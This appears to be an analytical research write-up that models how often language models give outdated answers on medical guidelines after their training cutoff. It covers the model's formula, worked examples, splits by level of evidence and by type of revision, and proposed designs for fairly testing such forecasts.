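No published study seems to have compared rates of guideline change with model errors topic by topic. The closest evidence comes from *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* and covers only two cancers. The US liver cancer guideline gets one to three updates a year, and 92.2% of the MedGUIDE questions based on it are still current. The lung cancer guideline gets four to six updates a year, and only 43.8% of its questions are. Test questions therefore go out of date faster on a fast-changing topic, but these percentages don't measure the models' errors.

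The same paper also tested how well Qwen3-4B could judge how far a cancer had spread, using cases with current answers. The model got 63.9% of the liver cases and 44.8% of the lung cases right, as the forecasting claim would predict. Training on current guidelines raised the scores to 80.8% and 58.4%, so the gap grew from 19 to 22 percentage points. This training should have narrowed the gap if outdated knowledge had caused it, so the lung cases were probably just harder.

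### The inputs

| Input | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | Chance per year that a recommendation changes | 6.3% |
| *t* | Time from the training cutoff to the user's question | 18 months (1.5 years) |
| *w* | Period before the cutoff in which new advice had little time to spread | 3 years |
| *a* | Chance that the model gives the old answer if the change came after the cutoff | 1 |
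| *b* | Chance that the model gives the old answer if the change came during the period *w* | 0.13, then 0.39 |

The value of *h* is the average rate from the Spanish survival study. The two values of *b* match the error rates of Claude Opus 4.5 (13%) and Qwen2.5 7B (39%) on Ahmed and colleagues' closed-book test of recent medical reversals. Setting *a* to 1 assumes that a model always gives the old answer when the advice changed after its cutoff. The map leaves out changes more than three years before the cutoff, since most models in that test made few or no errors on long-settled reversals.

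For *N* recommendations, the formula is:

outdated answers = *N* × {*a* × [1 − exp(−*ht*)] + *b* × [1 − exp(−*hw*)]}

### The result for 1,000 recommendations

The example starts with 1,000 recommendations:

- Changed after the cutoff: 1,000 × [1 − exp(−0.063 × 1.5)], or about 90
- Changed in the three years before the cutoff: 1,000 × [1 − exp(−0.063 × 3)], or about 172
- Outdated answers with *b* = 0.13: 90 × 1 + 172 × 0.13, or about 112
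- Outdated answers with *b* = 0.39: 90 × 1 + 172 × 0.39, or about 157

If users asked about every recommendation equally often, 11% to 16% of the answers would be outdated. The next table changes one input at a time from its starting value, with *b* at 0.13 unless the row gives another value.

| Change to the inputs | Changed after the cutoff | Changed in the three years before | Outdated answers |
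|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 172 | 112 |
| *b* = 0.39 | 90 | 172 | 157 |
| *a* = 0.5 | 90 | 172 | 67 |
| *t* = 6 months | 31 | 172 | 53 |
| *h* = 1.6%, the rate of downgrades and reversals in US cardiology | 24 | 47 | 30 |

The age of the model affects both the number and the source of its errors. Eighteen months after the cutoff, most of the predicted errors come from changes the model could not have read about. Six months after the cutoff, with *b* at 0.39, 67 of the 98 predicted errors come from changes before the cutoff. A developer preparing a release therefore needs a good estimate of *b* more than a precise cutoff date.

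### Why the true number is probably lower

The starting value of *h* counts every recommendation for which a new study could trigger an update. In the Spanish sample, 25 recommendations met that standard, but the new evidence reversed the direction of only one. The total therefore depends heavily on which changes count. Counting only reversals would give a prediction of about five outdated answers per 1,000, but this would be too strict because a changed dose or threshold can also make an old answer wrong.

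The value of *a* is also too high. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* found that models' answers sometimes follow guidelines newer than the models, and the training data may include the trials behind a change. In the hepatitis B test by Siepmann and colleagues, about half of GPT-4's answers from memory agreed with the new guideline. The test had only five patient cases, so it is weak evidence for an *a* of about 0.5.

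The test used for *b* mixes reversals from before and after the models' cutoffs, so its error rates include some errors that belong under *a*. It also counts unclear answers as wrong. TempoMed-Bench, by Guan and colleagues, has the same mix of reversals, and GPT-5 chose the outdated option 15% of the time on it. Using 0.15 for *b* would raise the total only slightly, to 116.

The formula also counts some recommendations twice. About 16 of the 1,000 would change both before and after the cutoff, and correcting for this removes two outdated answers when *b* is 0.13 and six when it is 0.39.

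112 is therefore closer to an upper bound than to a best estimate for an average topic. A topic that changes unusually fast could exceed it, since drug advice for COVID-19 changed many times faster than 6.3% a year.

### Dividing the map by evidence

With a single *h*, the map ranks topics only by their number of recommendations. It would be more useful with different rates for different kinds of advice, such as the yearly losses by level of evidence in the cardiology study by Neuman and colleagues. The American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014) notes that the level of evidence was available for only 448 of the 619 recommendations, so these rates leave out more than a quarter of them.

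A developer also needs to know how many recommendations fall into each group. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* found that 14.1% of the recommendations in 76 cardiology guidelines had the top level of evidence and 46.0% had the lowest. The share with top-level evidence changed little from 2013 to 2024, so it is a reasonable basis for a forecast. The table applies that mix to 1,000 cardiology recommendations, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.13.

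| Evidence | Recommendations | Lost per year | Outdated answers | Outdated answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several randomized trials | 141 | 1.7% | 4 | 3 |
| One trial or observational data | 399 | 3.5% | 26 | 6 |
| Expert opinion | 460 | 5.1% | 42 | 9 |

Some evidence suggests that models make more errors on weakly supported advice. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-4o-mini scored 94.0% on American Heart Association recommendations, making 158 errors. Of these, 81 were on recommendations based on limited data, 20 on those based on expert opinion, and three on those with the top level of evidence. That accuracy implies about 2,600 recommendations in total. If 11% to 14% of them had top-level evidence, as in other cardiology guidelines, the error rate was about 1% for that group and 7% for the rest.

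That pattern fits the map, but the errors may not be outdated answers. Most of them (115) involved weak recommendations in favor of a treatment, where a model's answers may express more doubt than the panel's. Maida and colleagues found that the content of GPT-5's answers on colonoscopy followed the guidelines closely regardless of the quality of the evidence, although they tested only 59 statements.

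### Dividing the map by type of revision

The type of revision determines whether the old answer is still usable. Additions don't belong in *h*, which describes changes to existing recommendations. Among the other revisions Zeng and colleagues collected, only 13% are removals or replacements, which usually make the old answer wrong. For most other types, whether the old answer is wrong depends on the question. For example, if a guideline extends a treatment from adults to teenagers, the old answer is still correct for adults.

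The next table splits 1,000 recommendations between three invented topics to show how these divisions can change a ranking. It assumes that several trials support 60% of the recommendations on drugs, 20% of those on procedures and none of those on rehabilitation. Opinion is assumed to support 10% of the recommendations on drugs, 30% on procedures and 80% on rehabilitation. The table also assumes that a change makes the old answer wrong 60% of the time for drugs and procedures, and 20% of the time for rehabilitation.

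| Invented topic | Recommendations | Outdated answers, single rate | Rates by evidence | Rates by evidence and type of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 400 | 45 | 19 | 11 |
| Procedures | 350 | 39 | 23 | 14 |
| Rehabilitation | 250 | 28 | 22 | 4 |

Drugs rank first with a single rate, last after the division by evidence, and second after both divisions. A hospital with time to check only one topic would check drugs if it used the simplest map and procedures if it used one of the others. The totals also fall, partly because the rates by evidence come from cardiology and are lower than 6.3%.

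A hospital would also have to consider how much harm an error could do. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* marks 6,632 of its 32,155 recommendations as safety-critical. GPT-4o gave the recommended advice for only 39% of these, so the hospital might check safety-critical topics first, even those whose guidance rarely changes.

### What developers disclose

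The map depends on a cutoff date, which users usually have to get from the developer. *norregel* (2026), a test of models on dated figures in Norwegian law, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish such dates and that Google's model card for the open Gemma 4 models gives the date of the pretraining data. The study had no cutoff date for the local models in its first round.

These dates don't show which subjects a model knows less well. No major developer seems to publish a forecast of outdated answers by topic. Developers are in the best position to make one, because they can search their training data for the old and new versions of a guideline. If the old version appears 50 times as often as the new one, *b* should be higher for that topic. Outsiders can do this only for models with public training data.

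Asking the model for its cutoff is a poor substitute. In 69 of its answers to the *norregel* questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its cutoff as April 2024, ten months before the reliable cutoff Anthropic states. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 reported a cutoff of August 2026 instead of January 2026 on several days, and that its other answers changed on exactly those days. With *h* at 6.3% and *a* at 1, a seven-month error in the cutoff shifts the forecast by about 35 outdated answers per 1,000.

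### How to test the map fairly

A fair test has to fix the forecast before anyone outside the guideline committee knows the new advice. Knauer and colleagues did this for one lymphoma guideline, by collecting the models' predictions two months before the official revision appeared. A test of an error map could follow these steps:

1. The researchers publish a probability of an outdated answer for every recommendation, along with the model's version, its cutoff and the scoring rules.
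2. They ask the model about every recommendation without search and save the answers, since a company can change a hosted model without changing its name.
3. When new guideline versions appear, specialists who have not seen the forecast decide which changes make the old answer wrong.
4. The researchers grade the saved answers as current, outdated or wrong for another reason.

The last step should also separate answers that were still correct at the model's cutoff from those already outdated. Elbadry and colleagues make this distinction for office-holders, and in medicine it would let researchers measure *a* and *b* separately. They could immediately test the forecast for changes before the cutoff, because the newer advice already exists.

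Testing the rest could take years with ordinary guidelines. Using BMJ Best Practice would be faster, since Bergamaschi and colleagues found substantive clinical changes in 140 of its topics within nine months. Researchers could also take an older model, build the map using only guideline history from before the model's cutoff, and compare it with what has changed since. But they would already know the outcome and may choose settings that fit it.

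AUROC would measure how well the map ranks recommendations by their risk of producing outdated answers. Calibration needs a separate check. If the map is well calibrated, about 10% of the recommendations with a 10% forecast should produce outdated answers. The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the answer was outdated, 0 if it wasn't), so lower scores are better.

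An error map needs a harder comparison than the one in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which compares its forecasts with a constant forecast of 50%. That constant forecast always has a Brier score of 0.25. If 11% of answers turn out to be outdated, a forecast of 11% for every recommendation scores 0.10 without distinguishing between topics. The map should beat that score, and also simple forecasts based on the age of the guideline, the amount of text about the topic, or the model's own uncertainty. If guideline age predicts outdated answers as well as the map does, there is no reason to collect revision histories.

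A sample of a thousand recommendations is enough to distinguish a true rate of 11% from one of 16% if the recommendations change independently. But many change together when a panel issues a new version of a guideline, so the number of guidelines matters more than the number of recommendations. Zeng and colleagues keep all versions of a guideline in the same part of their dataset for a similar reason. Researchers who adjust an error map using some guidelines should test it on others.

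*norregel* preregistered its hypotheses, including a comparison of outdated answers before and after the cutoff, but still ran short of data. In the first round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 had too few items after their cutoffs. The only usable comparison involved a model that answered 0.5% of the main questions correctly and gave uninterpretable answers to 94.0%. In a later round, outdated answers were 17.8 percentage points more common for figures that changed after the cutoff. But only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B had enough data for separate results, and the scoring could not distinguish an outdated answer from a known figure given for the wrong date.

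### Objections to the map

Guideline revisions follow committee schedules, so a guideline can look stable because nobody has reviewed it. Martínez García and colleagues found that only 21 of NICE's 166 current guidelines in May 2013 were updated versions, and that the gap between versions in their sample ranged from 4.3 to 9.0 years.

Update schedules can also improve a forecast. If official advice is the standard for a correct answer, the old answer becomes outdated when new advice is published, and many guideline bodies announce their planned updates. A developer could raise *h* for a guideline due next year. To find advice that newer evidence has already superseded, the developer should count new trials instead, as the Spanish team did.

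You can't learn much about a single question from an average, whatever inputs the map uses. Suppose a fifth of a topic's recommendations change at 40% a year and the rest at 2%, the mixture that fitted the Spanish data. After 18 months, 45% of the fragile group and 3% of the durable group would have changed, but the map would show only the average of 11%. A hospital can use that figure to decide which topics to check first, but a doctor can't use it to judge whether a particular answer is current.

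A longer history of each guideline would help identify the fragile recommendations, but many of the guideline sequences that Guan and colleagues assembled contain only one earlier version.

**Forecasts based on history fail when a long pattern breaks, because past rates give no warning of the change.** In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, models had to predict whether the Bank of Korea would leave its interest rate unchanged in July 2026. After a long series of unchanged rates, models without search gave another hold a probability of 60% to 83%, but the bank raised the rate. Models that could read about the committee's split vote and rising inflation gave a hold a probability of at most 30%.

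Some medical reversals also have early signs. Researchers register large trials years before the results appear, so a developer could raise *h* for any recommendation that a trial is testing. This would have flagged beta-blockers after a heart attack long before 2024, but not the 2026 change to the US childhood vaccine schedule, which did not follow from a new trial. For changes like that, a developer or hospital needs a way to issue warnings after release.

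**Search changes the errors.** In the same forecasting benchmark, search moved forecasts from worse than a constant 50% forecast to better on 41 questions, and from better to worse on 11. On another 76, about a quarter of the total, forecasts were worse than the constant 50% with or without search. These questions were not about medicine, but search had similarly mixed results in the guideline tests, so a product with search needs its own error map.

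The type of revision would still matter in that map, but differently. With the updated guideline text in its input, Qwen3 4B fully incorporated 72% of removals but only 41% of replacements. The odds that it included every part of a new recommendation fell by about half with each standard deviation increase in the recommendation's length. A hospital whose search tool reliably finds the current guideline may therefore benefit more from checking long recommendations that replace earlier ones than from checking recommendations that change often.
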